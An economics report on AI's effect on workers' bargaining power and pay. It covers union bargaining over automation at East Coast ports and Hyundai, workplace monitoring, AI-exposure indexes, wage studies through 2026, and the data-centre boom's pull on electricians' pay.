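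Under the wage formula, the threat of automation lowers a union worker's wage more than a non-union worker's, because she gets a larger share of the gain that the threat reduces. In the earlier example, a robot that would earn the employer $10 an hour cuts the electrician's wage from $32 to $31. If a union raised her share of the gain from a tenth to four-tenths, she would earn $38 without the robot and $34 with it. She would lose $4 instead of $1, but she would still earn $3 more than a non-union worker facing the same robot.

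Byambasuren's *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (2025) measures the gap between what German workers add to output and what they receive. Workers at an average manufacturer get 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. Exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weak. Arnoud's and Byambasuren's findings are compatible, because strong unions may lose more money to the threat of automation and still leave their members better placed.

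### Software as a supervisor

AI can also weaken workers' bargaining power by making them easier to monitor. Drawing on the economist Samuel Bowles, Bivens and Zipperer write that an employer who can't see whether people are working hard can either supervise them more closely or pay them enough that they don't want to risk being fired. Suppose a day of easing off is worth $5 to a worker and carries a 1 in 100 chance of being caught and fired. The job must then be worth at least $500 more than the worker's next-best option to deter this. If tracking software raises the chance to 1 in 10, a $50 premium is enough, so the employer can pay less.

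AI makes this kind of supervision much cheaper. Firms have long been able to put a camera in every van, but they had to pay someone to watch the footage.

Employers fitted black boxes to long-distance lorries years ago to check that drivers took their required rest. Bivens and Zipperer report that a main attraction for employers now is that the boxes let them pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. The boxes could also help drivers. During the supply-chain crisis of 2021 and 2022, many drivers queued at ports for hours or days without pay, and the boxes could have proved that they were there. Bivens and Zipperer think the Teamsters, the union that dominated American trucking in the 1950s, would have been strong enough then to reject the boxes. Pay in trucking fell relative to other work after deregulation and the loss of union jobs, which began in the 1970s, well before most lorries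 carried trackers.

Closer tracking doesn't reliably make work safer. The United States required electronic logs in most long-distance lorries from December 2017. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in 2021 that drivers at small firms broke the rest rules less often afterwards, but accidents did not fall and unsafe driving such as speeding increased. Drivers who could no longer exceed their permitted hours apparently tried to make up the time by driving faster.

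In warehouses, machines can set the pace of work directly. Bivens and Zipperer describe an Amazon worker's job in which one robot took away each full rack as another brought an empty one, and they note that others have linked the fast pace to high injury rates. Gordon Burtch and colleagues compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found about 40% fewer severe injuries but about 77% more minor ones in those with robots. This is what one would expect if robots take over the heavy lifting and the remaining work becomes faster and more repetitive. An employer could keep robots for the heavy lifting and slow the pace, so the minor injuries are partly a management choice.

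Scheduling software is similar. It can change shifts at short notice to match demand, and Joshua Choper, Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett have found that service workers with unpredictable schedules are more likely to quit. When researchers persuaded some managers at the clothing chain Gap to give staff steadier hours, sales in those shops rose by 7%. Both studies looked at unstable hours in general, not AI in particular.

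There is less direct evidence on pay than on injuries or turnover, so the theory that cheap monitoring lowers wages is supported mainly by reasoning. Workers can use union contracts to refuse some monitoring. In 2023 the Teamsters won a ban on driver-facing cameras in UPS delivery vans, a veto that drivers at non-union firms lack.

### What the dockworkers won

Workers have their own threat, which is to stop production. This threat works best where employers can't quickly hire substitutes and can't store the product. A port has both problems, since crane operators take time to train and ships keep arriving.

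In October 2024 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. The employers agreed to the pay rise almost at once, but the two sides did not settle automation until 8 January 2025, as gCaptain's *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* recounts. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract that February. It covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports until September 2030.

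The basic hourly rate will rise from $39 to $63, an average of about 8% a year, according to gCaptain's *US East and Gulf Coast Dockworkers Ratify New Six-Year Contract*. Employers can still introduce limited automation equipment under the contract if they also guarantee union jobs, as FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports. These terms can fairly be described both as protections against automation, as the union, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), advertised them, and as accommodations for technology, as the trade press called them.

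### What Hyundai's workers won

The dispute at Hyundai was the first big test of whether a union could bargain over humanoid robots before they arrived. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and plans to start using Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robots at its plant in Georgia, US, in 2028. In January 2026, Hyundai's Korean union warned that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without an agreement (Reuters, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026).

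*Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June the union was asking for guaranteed employment under AI, and more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members had voted to strike. Partial strikes began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each of the two shifts stopped for 60 hours in total. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites industry estimates that the company lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales.

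| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | A veto and guaranteed jobs | Information on new projects and talks about their effect on jobs |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| This year's bonus | 30% of last year's net profit | Four months' base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonuses | An increase | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
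| Retirement age | Higher than 60 | 65, if the law changes |

Hyundai Motor also promised to hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028, and to drop ten asset seizures worth 21.37 billion won that it had sought over past union action (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement*). In return, the union accepted that the company needed robots to survive (Financial News, 2026, *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days*).

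The union did well on money. The strikes cost each worker roughly a third of a month's base pay, which the rise in base pay will cover within about a year. The union won very little on robots. The wording in AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) makes clear that the deal includes a promise to discuss jobs, but not to keep them. Only 62% of those who voted accepted the deal. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders, reports that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in the past decade, so 500 new ones would replace about a twentieth of them.

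### Whether rivals can go round a union

Critics of the worker-power view say that a union can delay automation at one firm but can't stop the firm's competitors from automating. If the union keeps the firm's costs high, customers will eventually switch to those competitors, and the union's members will lose their jobs anyway.

Four weeks after the Korean deal, Hyundai itself opened a centre in Georgia to train Atlas to sort parts and prepare materials (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). It plans to use about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years, and to build an American factory that could make 30,000 a year. The Korean union has no say over the Georgia plant. If Atlas works well there, Hyundai can threaten to build more cars in Georgia and fewer in Korea, whatever the Korean contract requires.

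Ports are harder to avoid. Goods for shops in New York can land in Canada or California, but the overland journey adds time and cost, and no automated terminal in China can unload them. The dockworkers have competed with automated terminals for years. In 2008 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted employers' right to automate, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with few people. The East Coast union still won a 62% pay rise.

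Automated ports have also performed worse than their owners hoped, so the rivals' advantage is smaller than it seems. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey found that automation had cut ports' operating costs by 15% to 35%, but that productivity had fallen by 7% to 15%. A port that keeps its dockworkers loses little business to slower automated rivals. That could change as AI improves the machines, and the current contract runs only until 2030.

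An older deal shows what dockworkers can win when automation works. In 1960, shortly before shipping containers replaced loading by hand, the West Coast union agreed to let employers mechanize. In exchange, employers shared the savings by paying about $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The number of dock jobs fell steeply over the following decades, but the dockworkers who stayed became some of the best-paid manual workers in the country.

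Many manual workers do local work of this kind. An electrician in Leeds competes only with robots used in Leeds, so unions, licences and building codes can protect her for longer than they can protect a car worker, who also competes with automated factories abroad. Non-union firms in the same town are a more immediate problem for her, as non-union firms were for the Teamsters after trucking was deregulated. A union that covers most of a local trade can bargain over machines much more effectively than one that covers a single firm.

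Workers can bargain only when hiring them produces a gain to share with the employer. Once a robot is the better deal for the employer, there is no gain to share, and even a union that could double an electrician's share would win nothing. Bivens and Zipperer doubt that AI will take the economy to that point, and at the Economic Policy Institute's May 2026 webinar they described their alarm as "pretty low". When asked what they would do if they were wrong, they said the owners of AI would receive the gains and ownership would have to be redistributed.

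## Whether pay has shifted toward manual work since 2022

Pay records can show whether AI has already changed workers' bargaining power. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most researchers treat 2022 as the last year before generative AI. Since then, workers in office jobs that AI can do have lost ground in pay, entry-level hiring or both, and manual workers have gained relative to them. But American manual pay rose barely faster than prices in the year to June 2026, and the pay gap between graduates and other workers had stopped growing long before ChatGPT.

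### Three ways to measure exposure

Most studies compare occupations highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones, so their results depend on how they measure exposure. Nearly all start from O*NET, a US government database that lists 20 to 30 tasks for each of about 830 occupations.

One method is to rate what AI could do. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the most widely used ratings in 2024. Human annotators and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. An occupation's score, between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of its tasks that a model could speed up that much.

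Another method measures what people use AI for. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, matches users' conversations to O*NET tasks and publishes how much of each occupation's work it observes people doing with Claude. Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, report in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that the average occupation scores 0.17 on this measure and 0.33 on Eloundou's ratings. Usage is lower because people don't yet use AI for everything it can do, and because Anthropic sees only its own customers.

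Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts instead from what makes a task hard for machines in general. He had AI models score 19,000 tasks on how much people vary in ability, how much digital data exists about the task, how far it depends on knowledge that people can't put into words, and how much more efficiently the brain does it than software does. The first criterion comes from an evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. Nearly every able-bodied person can climb a ladder with a toolbox because human movement evolved over millions of years. Algebra is too recent for evolution to have had much effect on it, so people vary widely in ability and human performance is easier for machines to surpass.

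Manual work scores near the bottom on all of these measures. On Schaal's index, maintenance, farming and construction score lowest, and management, science and engineering score highest. Eloundou's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with Schaal's and 0.65 with Anthropic's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The measures differ most on highly exposed office jobs and least on jobs such as janitor.

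This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The measures share the same task lists, two of them use AI models as judges, and today's AI mostly handles text and computer work, which is the main part of few manual jobs. Schaal's index is not positively correlated with indexes from before large language models existed. "Low exposure" in these studies therefore means little exposure to chatbots and software agents, so a warehouse picker scores low even where robots already pick goods.

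Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, find that AI exposure rises with pay and education for both men and women and across racial groups. Comparing more and less exposed workers therefore largely means comparing better-paid and worse-paid ones, so anything else that raised low pay after 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

### Pay in exposed occupations

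*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) is the most careful study of pay so far. It uses official wage data on 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025 and compares occupations within the same industry and year, so that a bad year for banks or software firms would not distort the result. It also adjusts for how easily people can do each job from home. Pay in occupations more and less exposed to AI moved together until 2022. In 2024, median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure, relative to one at the 10th, was 6.7% lower than the earlier pattern implied. In 2025 it was 4.9% lower. The study found no detectable loss of jobs.

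Pay in job offers changed more than existing pay, as one would expect if employers find it easier to offer new hires less than to cut current employees' salaries. In data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online résumés and job advertisements, the same step up in exposure was associated with 8.7% lower advertised pay and 10.8% lower starting pay by 2026. Junior positions lost about 7.5%, mid-level positions lost about 3.2%, and senior positions showed no clear loss. Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as younger ones, so rank mattered more than age.

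Azar and colleagues also found a likely reason for the pay losses. The yearly rate at which workers in exposed jobs moved straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while the rate at which they left work altogether did not rise. In terms of the wage formula, exposed office workers kept their jobs but their outside options got worse, so employers could pay them less without losing them.

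The size of the pay gap is uncertain. Azar and colleagues weight occupations so that the more and less exposed ones are similar in other ways. This gives an average gap of 4.6% since 2023. Their estimate without weighting implies a gap of about 1.3%, and a different weighting method implies about 6.8%. The gap is negative in every version they tried.

The study does not directly measure manual pay, because it covers only knowledge-intensive industries such as finance, information and professional services. The only part of the sample with many manual workers is administrative and support services, which includes cleaning and security firms, and the effect there was small and could be due to chance. The method also compares occupations, so a gap could open because exposed workers' pay fell, other workers' pay rose, or both.

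One result suggests that workers less exposed to AI have not become harder to keep. Azar and colleagues estimated how many fewer people leave when an employer pays more. In the most exposed fifth of the sample, 1% higher pay reduced departures by about 5.2% before ChatGPT and by about 2.9% afterwards. In the least exposed fifth, the figure fell from about 1.9% to 1.4%. Employers apparently gained power over both groups, but more over the exposed one. The data come from online résumés, though, and few manual workers have a professional profile, so the least exposed people in the sample are not typical manual workers.

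Edlich and Slok found a bigger effect with a simpler method. They classed occupations that scored 0.5 or above on Anthropic's index as highly exposed, and compared their pay before and after 2023 with that of all other occupations, 321 in total. Only 11 occupations, including programmers and customer service representatives, score that high, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). Real pay in those occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the others, a gap Edlich and Slok value at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million people, or about $4,800 each. They found no significant effect on employment.

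The loss was largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where exposed workers' pay fell 10.7% behind that of other low-paid workers. Exposed workers in the best-paid quarter showed no significant loss. The low-paid group offers the study's closest comparison of office and manual workers on similar pay, because many low-paid workers in less exposed jobs cook, clean or drive. But the result depends on very few occupations. The estimated 24.3% loss for exposed service jobs comes from only 239 yearly observations, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about it.

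The study found no significant effect on blue-collar pay, and suggests that AI may have had little reach into physical work. That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The estimate is a large loss, with a margin of error that runs from 57% lower pay to 9% higher. Hardly any blue-collar occupations score above 0.5 for AI exposure, so the data offer little from which to estimate an effect.

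Apollo invests in many businesses, and its economists write partly for its clients, so their headline number deserves less trust than their design. The design's one serious weakness is that it subtracts the average change in pay each year but does not compare workers within an industry. If the shortage of restaurant and warehouse staff after the pandemic pushed up pay in less exposed jobs, that would appear as a loss for exposed workers.

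### Entry-level jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), finds that AI has affected jobs rather than pay. It uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million people a month up to June 2026.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people in exposed jobs but did not lay off more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them. Young workers' employment held steady or grew in occupations where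 people mostly use Claude to help them do tasks.

The two studies conflict less on jobs than on pay. People aged 22 to 25 are under a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large drop in their employment hardly changes the total, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay between more and less exposed workers, and no obvious relationship between exposure and young recruits' starting pay. Their records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the pay in the most exposed jobs, so employers could have cut those without the data showing it. Such cuts cannot explain why Azar and colleagues also found a fall in advertised wages. Differences in industry and method might explain it, but nobody has yet reconciled the two studies.

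Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks shrink it. Young workers' employment fell about 18 points in the most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference was 9 points after they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. About 13 of the roughly 30 points lost since the 2020 peak reversed a pandemic boom in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in a national census survey and 13.2 points in the ADP data.

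Job postings point in the same direction, though the figures fluctuate. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations was 29% in September 2026, down from 40% in July.

The important question for manual workers is whether young people who would have taken office jobs have crowded into less exposed work instead. There is little sign of this up to mid-2026, at least among larger employers, which make up most of the ADP sample. If it were happening, employment in less exposed work should have grown faster for young people than for older people. But between late 2022 and June 2026, employment in the three less exposed fifths of occupations grew by 5% to 16% in every age group, with no clear order by age. Azar and colleagues likewise found that exposed workers stayed where they were. The less exposed occupations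 include some office work, so the total could hide a rush into one manual trade.

### What explains the fall in the college premium

In *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate that the premium graduates earn over other workers fell from 0.626 to 0.575 on a logarithmic scale between 2022 and 2026, and that AI might account for about 28% of the fall. They base that share on two findings: graduates work in jobs more exposed to AI, and by 2026 pay in a fully exposed occupation had fallen about 0.086 behind pay in a wholly unexposed one, on the same scale.

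The premium fell by 0.051, and 28% of that is 0.014, so exposure accounts for a small relative gain for non-graduates, about 1.4% over four years. The three economists call the link non-causal. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on his blog, wrote that he does not see AI as driving the change.

The other 72% needs a different explanation. Bengali and colleagues found that demand for graduates had been growing more slowly since about 2000, which explains a stall in the skill premium but not a drop. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) argue in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* that employers need highly skilled people when a technology is new and fewer of them as it ages, which could explain a drop. In their account, which does not depend on AI, a surge of new technologies from the 1970s raised the premium by 32%, and the rise began to reverse in the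 2010s because invention had slowed in the 2000s.

This theory explains the stall better than the timing of the fall. Ageing technology should have lowered the premium gradually, but the premium dropped sharply after 2022. Relative demand for graduates also shrank over several years for the first time in records going back to 1914. Something new happened around 2022, and possible causes include AI and the unusual job market after the pandemic.

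### Pay by type of work up to 2026

The Employment Cost Index has the best American data on pay for each type of work. It tracks pay for a fixed mix of jobs, so the average does not move when low-paid people join or leave the workforce. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index for wages and salaries, for civilian workers*. The last column subtracts inflation of about 3.5%, the rate implied by the 0.3% fall in average real wages in the Bureau's *Employment Cost Index News Release* (2026).

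| Type of work | Pay rise since end of 2005 | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Year to June 2026, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, maintenance and natural resources | 77% | 3.9% | 3.8% | +0.3% |
| Service | 92% | 3.7% | 3.4% | −0.1% |
| Production, transport and moving materials | 86% | 3.5% | 3.2% | −0.3% |
| Management and professional | 70% | 3.5% | 3.3% | −0.2% |
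| Office and administrative support | 82% | 3.5% | 3.2% | −0.3% |
| Sales | 78% | 4.1% | 1.4% | −2.0% |

Manual pay has been catching up with professional pay for two decades. Service workers' pay rose by about 0.6% a year relative to managers' and professionals' pay from the end of 2005 to June 2026, but by only about 0.1% in the last year. Production and transport workers gained about 0.4% a year over the full period but fell slightly behind in the last year. Only construction and maintenance workers gained faster, at about 0.5% in the last year compared with about 0.2% a year over the full period. If AI were making physical work in general scarcer, relative pay should have risen faster in all three groups as AI improved.

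Pay in office and administrative support is also hard to reconcile with a strong AI effect. Clerks do some of the work most exposed to AI, yet their pay rose by 3.2%, as much as that of production and transport workers. Pay for sales staff lagged far behind, but many of them earn commission, so their pay varies with customers' spending.

These figures show a smaller shift than the weekly earnings for the third quarter of 2026, which favoured service workers over managers. Median weekly earnings come from a household survey and change with hours and with who has a full-time job. They are also erratic. The median for all full-time workers rose 4.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 1.5% in the following year. The Employment Cost Index is a better guide to what employers pay for a given job, though even there a difference of a tenth or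 two of a percentage point can be chance.

Since June, pay has fallen further behind prices. Private-sector wages rose 3.1% in the year to September 2026 but fell 0.6% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index Summary* (2026). Union members' wages rose 4.3%, against 3.0% for other workers. This 1.3-point gap is more than twice the gap between construction workers and professionals in the year to June, which fits the argument that unions matter more than technology. Some of the gap may be delayed catch-up, because union contracts fix pay years in advance and many now in force were signed after the high inflation of 2021 to 2023.

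### Other reasons for low pay to rise

Employers were short of staff after the pandemic, especially in restaurants, warehouses and care homes. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in 2023 that the resulting pay rises had, in three years, undone about a third of the growth in American wage inequality since 1980. These rises came almost entirely before employers were using generative AI, and any comparison that starts partway through them will include some of the effect of the staff shortage.

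That boost has been fading. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that pay growth slowed by more than a percentage point between mid-2025 and mid-2026 in transport and warehousing, property, and hotels and restaurants, the industries that had been raising pay fastest. Revelio Labs, in *The wage divide is widening again and AI may be to blame*, finds that low wages, which had been catching up, are falling behind again, and that among low-paid workers, pay grew least in the occupations that use AI most. Pay may therefore be growing more slowly for low-paid call-centre workers than for low-paid cleaners.

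Minimum wages and immigration limits also raise low pay. About thirty states have a minimum wage above the federal $7.25 an hour, and many raise it each year with inflation. This lifts pay for cooks and cleaners but not for electricians, who earn far more. Immigration limits particularly reduce the supply of construction workers, because about a quarter of those in America are immigrants. Construction and maintenance is the only manual group whose pay has pulled ahead faster, so tighter immigration and data centre construction are both serious alternatives to AI as explanations.

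Employment data show no general boom in manual work. US blue-collar industries lost 166,000 jobs in the year to January 2026, a small number next to the 34 million Americans in construction, maintenance, production and transport occupations. But the bottleneck argument predicts job gains, since AI should raise both pay and employment if it makes manual workers scarce by increasing demand for them. A shortage of workers can raise pay even while employment falls.

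Unemployment is also still lower among graduates. In late 2025 it was about 3% for graduates aged 25 and over and a little over 4% for people with only a high-school diploma, according to official figures. The gap has narrowed, according to a Burning Glass Institute analysis cited in Guastella's *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (2026). Some of the narrowing comes from new graduates, whose unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Overall unemployment was 4.1% in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so the job market was not weak for everyone.

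The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that 75.2% of people who finished a vocational programme in 2024 were in work that year, against 69.6% of those who finished a bachelor's degree. But the vocational group had only 114,000 people, compared with nearly 1.25 million graduates. The supply of new tradespeople is small enough that a few data centres or retirements could change their prospects even if the value of manual work as a whole stayed the same.

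### Manual pay in China

China provides a useful check because its minimum wages, immigration rules and pandemic differed from America's. In *Chinese blue-collar wage growth outpaces white-collar jobs*, Capelouto (2026) reports that blue-collar incomes there have grown faster than office workers' for six years running, and sees this as a sign of a strong gig economy. Xinhua's *Изменение рынка труда Китая* (2026), a Russian-language account of a survey with 28,450 responses, reports seven years of faster growth, starting in 2019. In both accounts, the trend began well before ChatGPT.

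The monthly pay gap between the two groups peaked at 3,344 yuan in 2013 and fell to 2,250 yuan by 2025, a decline of about 90 yuan a year. The survey's researchers forecast a gap of 2,020 yuan by 2027, which would speed up the decline only slightly, to about 115 yuan a year.

Pay gains among manual workers are uneven, and the pattern has little to do with AI. Nannies for newborn babies, food-delivery riders and lorry drivers earn the most, over 8,200 yuan a month, while security guards and cleaners earn the least and their pay is rising very slowly. If AI were raising manual pay generally by reducing the value of office work, cleaners should share in the gain. Monthly income doesn't account for hours worked, and delivery riders often work long hours. The number of riders grew by 6% in 2025 to 15.9 million, while the numbers of taxi and lorry drivers each fell by 2%.

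### Telling a relative gain from an absolute one

According to the Employment Cost Index, construction and maintenance pay rose 1.4 percentage points more than sales and office pay in the year to June 2026. After inflation, construction and maintenance pay rose by about 0.3% and sales and office pay fell by about 1.1%, so by this rough split, nearly four-fifths of the relative gain came from the fall in sales and office pay. Construction and maintenance pay also rose 0.5 points more than pay for managers and professionals, and a little over half of that gain came from the rise in construction and maintenance pay after inflation.

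The same construction and maintenance group had gained about 1.2% after inflation the year before, so its real pay growth slowed sharply during a year in which AI improved quickly. Higher inflation explains nearly all of the slowdown, since pay in dollars rose by almost the same amount in both years.

Several different forces could produce a relative gain, but they would leave different traces in other data.

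| What is happening | Manual pay after inflation | Manual workers changing employer | Where new manual workers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes physical work scarcer | Rises | More often | Mostly school and other manual jobs at first |
| AI only lowers office pay | Stays flat | As often as before | No change |
| Displaced office workers crowd in | Falls | Less often | Shrinking office occupations |
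| Staff shortages with no link to AI | Rises | More often | Fewer newcomers than employers need |

American pay in 2026 looks most like the second case. But we can't tell the first case from the last by pay alone, since both raise manual pay. Comparing cities could help. If AI raises demand for plumbers by making other work cheaper and customers richer, plumbers should gain most in cities where firms have adopted AI fastest, even if those cities have ordinary levels of building and immigration.

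Data on moves between employers would be the most direct evidence about bargaining power, because workers with good outside options take them. Payroll records such as ADP's show when a person moves from one employer to another. The official household survey asks people about their occupation in successive months, so researchers could use it to follow laid-off office workers into manual jobs. Azar and colleagues have already built a method for the payroll test and applied it to finance and software. It would work just as well for construction, transport and hospitals, where most manual workers are.

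## Whether the data-centre boom explains the rise in trades pay

AI could be raising the pay of construction and maintenance workers in two ways. The bottleneck effect would increase demand for physical work everywhere. Separately, some of the workers whose relative pay has been rising build the data centres that AI runs on. Technology companies need electricians to wire these buildings whether or not the AI proves useful, but that demand lasts only until construction ends.

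A data-centre building boom should mainly raise pay in the trades that data centres use, at the firms that build them. If AI raises demand for manual work by making cognitive work cheaper, pay should also rise in towns with no data centre, for roofers and for electricians who wire houses.

### Where pay has risen

The accounting firm KPMG published the most detailed figures in November 2026. It found that weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026 in the 12 states with the most data centre construction (reported in Osmonbekov, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, 2026). Pay across all industries nationwide rose about 4% a year, so these tradespeople's pay rose a little under 6% relative to the national average over the two years.

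Pay also depended on what the electricians were wiring. Nationally, pay at non-residential electrical contractors rose 6.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while pay at residential ones rose 2.6%, the widest gap since at least 2000. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Osmonbekov, non-residential trade contractors added 80,600 jobs in the year to November 2026, while residential ones lost 27,800. If AI were making electricians scarce in general, those who wire houses should have gained too.

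House building has slumped, which could also open a gap in pay growth between non-residential and residential electrical contractors. Housing starts fell 5.2% in September 2026 to an annual rate of 1.22 million, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Starts Down as Affordability Challenges Persist* (2026). The National League of Cities' *Building the Skilled Labor Workforce to Facilitate Housing Production* (2026) attributes the loss of more than 41,000 residential construction jobs in 2025 to high interest rates and unaffordable prices. Measured against the 4% average for all industries, roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from fast pay growth at non-residential contractors and a third from slow growth at residential ones.

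KPMG's figures probably overstate the rise in hourly pay because they measure weekly pay, which includes overtime. Data centre developers pay readily for overtime, so some of the 7% comes from longer hours. And when an experienced electrician leaves a house builder for a data centre, average pay at the house builder falls even if nobody there takes a pay cut.

Local comparisons are less clear. The payroll company Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots* uses records from more than 400,000 small and medium-sized firms to compare counties with heavy data centre construction with all others. Tradespeople in the hotspots earned about 7% more, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Hotspots Boost Skilled Trade Pay*. Plumbers and pipefitters earned 20% more and cooling technicians 4.3% more, but electricians' pay was not significantly different. CRE Daily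 suggests this is because many electricians work for larger contractors, which Gusto's data leave out. Plumbers' pay in the hotspots may also have been high before the data centres came.

Two county-level studies seem to disagree about whether data centres raise local wages. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright's *New evidence on data center employment effects*, published by Brookings, compares places that have data centres with places where companies announced one and then cancelled it, and finds that data centres left local wages unchanged between 2003 and 2024. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, by Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), finds that data centres raised local wages between 1995 and 2020, and that construction employment rose most in the early years. But its wage figure comes from county totals on tax returns, which rise when more people work in a county, even if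 nobody is paid more. Both studies mostly cover data centres built before the current boom.

Local comparisons can also miss gains because electricians travel. At the peak of demand, the Kansas City branch of the electricians' union had 1,200 travelling workers in the area on top of its own 3,700 members, according to The Pitch's *Kansas City data centers and AI flip the script on job security*. If an electrician in Ohio can take a job in Kansas City, her employer in Ohio may have to pay more to keep her. Pay would then rise in both places, and comparing them would show little of the gain.

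Builders' reports also suggest that the shortage is narrow. The consultancy Turner & Townsend found that 87% of construction markets around the world were short of specialist mechanical, electrical and plumbing workers, according to the trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres. Yet more than 79% of markets for hotels, housing and commercial buildings had balanced or spare capacity.

### How many manual workers the boom reaches

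Non-residential trade contractors employed 2.99 million people in September 2026, according to the FRED data series *All Employees, Nonresidential Specialty Trade Contractors* (2026) from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That is about 5% of the 60.7 million people in the three broad manual groups. The share working on data centres is smaller, because these firms have office staff and many of their tradespeople work on schools, shops and hospitals.

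Narrower measures give much smaller numbers. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that AI data centres will require between 63,000 and just over 140,000 more skilled tradespeople than the trades would otherwise need. Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures* forecasts that data centres will account for 4.5% of American construction activity in 2030. The Home Builders Institute's *Construction Labor Market Report Fall 2025* puts the construction labour force at 11.9 million, and 4.5% of that is about 536,000 people.

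| Group | People | Share of the broad manual groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at non-residential trade contractors | 2,990,600 | 4.9% |
| Data centres' share of construction workers in 2030, by value of work | 536,000 | 0.9% |
| Extra tradespeople for AI data centres, highest scenario | 140,000 | 0.2% |
| Extra tradespeople for AI data centres, lowest scenario | 63,000 | 0.1% |

A boom this size can't raise pay much for manual workers as a whole, but it could explain why construction and maintenance pay has pulled ahead. Non-residential trade contractors employ about a fifth as many people as there are construction and maintenance workers. If the contractors' workers saw their pay rise 2 percentage points faster than the rest of the group's, the group's average would rise by an extra 0.4 points. In the year to June 2026, the group's lead over managers and professionals grew by 0.5 points.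 So the non-residential boom, of which data centres are the fastest-growing part, could account for most of the gain that looked like evidence for the bottleneck argument.

### Why developers can outbid house builders

In Abilene, Texas, a data centre offered electricians twice what a local house builder's subcontractors could pay. The builder's electrical contractor lost two lead workers and several helpers to it, according to the Texas Tribune. In the wage formula, the data centre's offer is an outside option that exceeds the worker's output for the builder. If an electrician produces $50 an hour for the builder and the data centre pays $60, he would lose $10 an hour by matching its wage.

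Wages are a small part of the cost of a data centre. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of capacity takes about 1,800 electrician-hours. Paying every electrician $50 an hour more would add $90,000 a megawatt, or about 1% of a typical construction cost of around $10 million, excluding chips. If a megawatt of computing brings in $10 million a year, the developer recovers the extra pay by opening about three days earlier. Even if the work took five times as many hours, opening two and a half weeks earlier would cover the extra pay.

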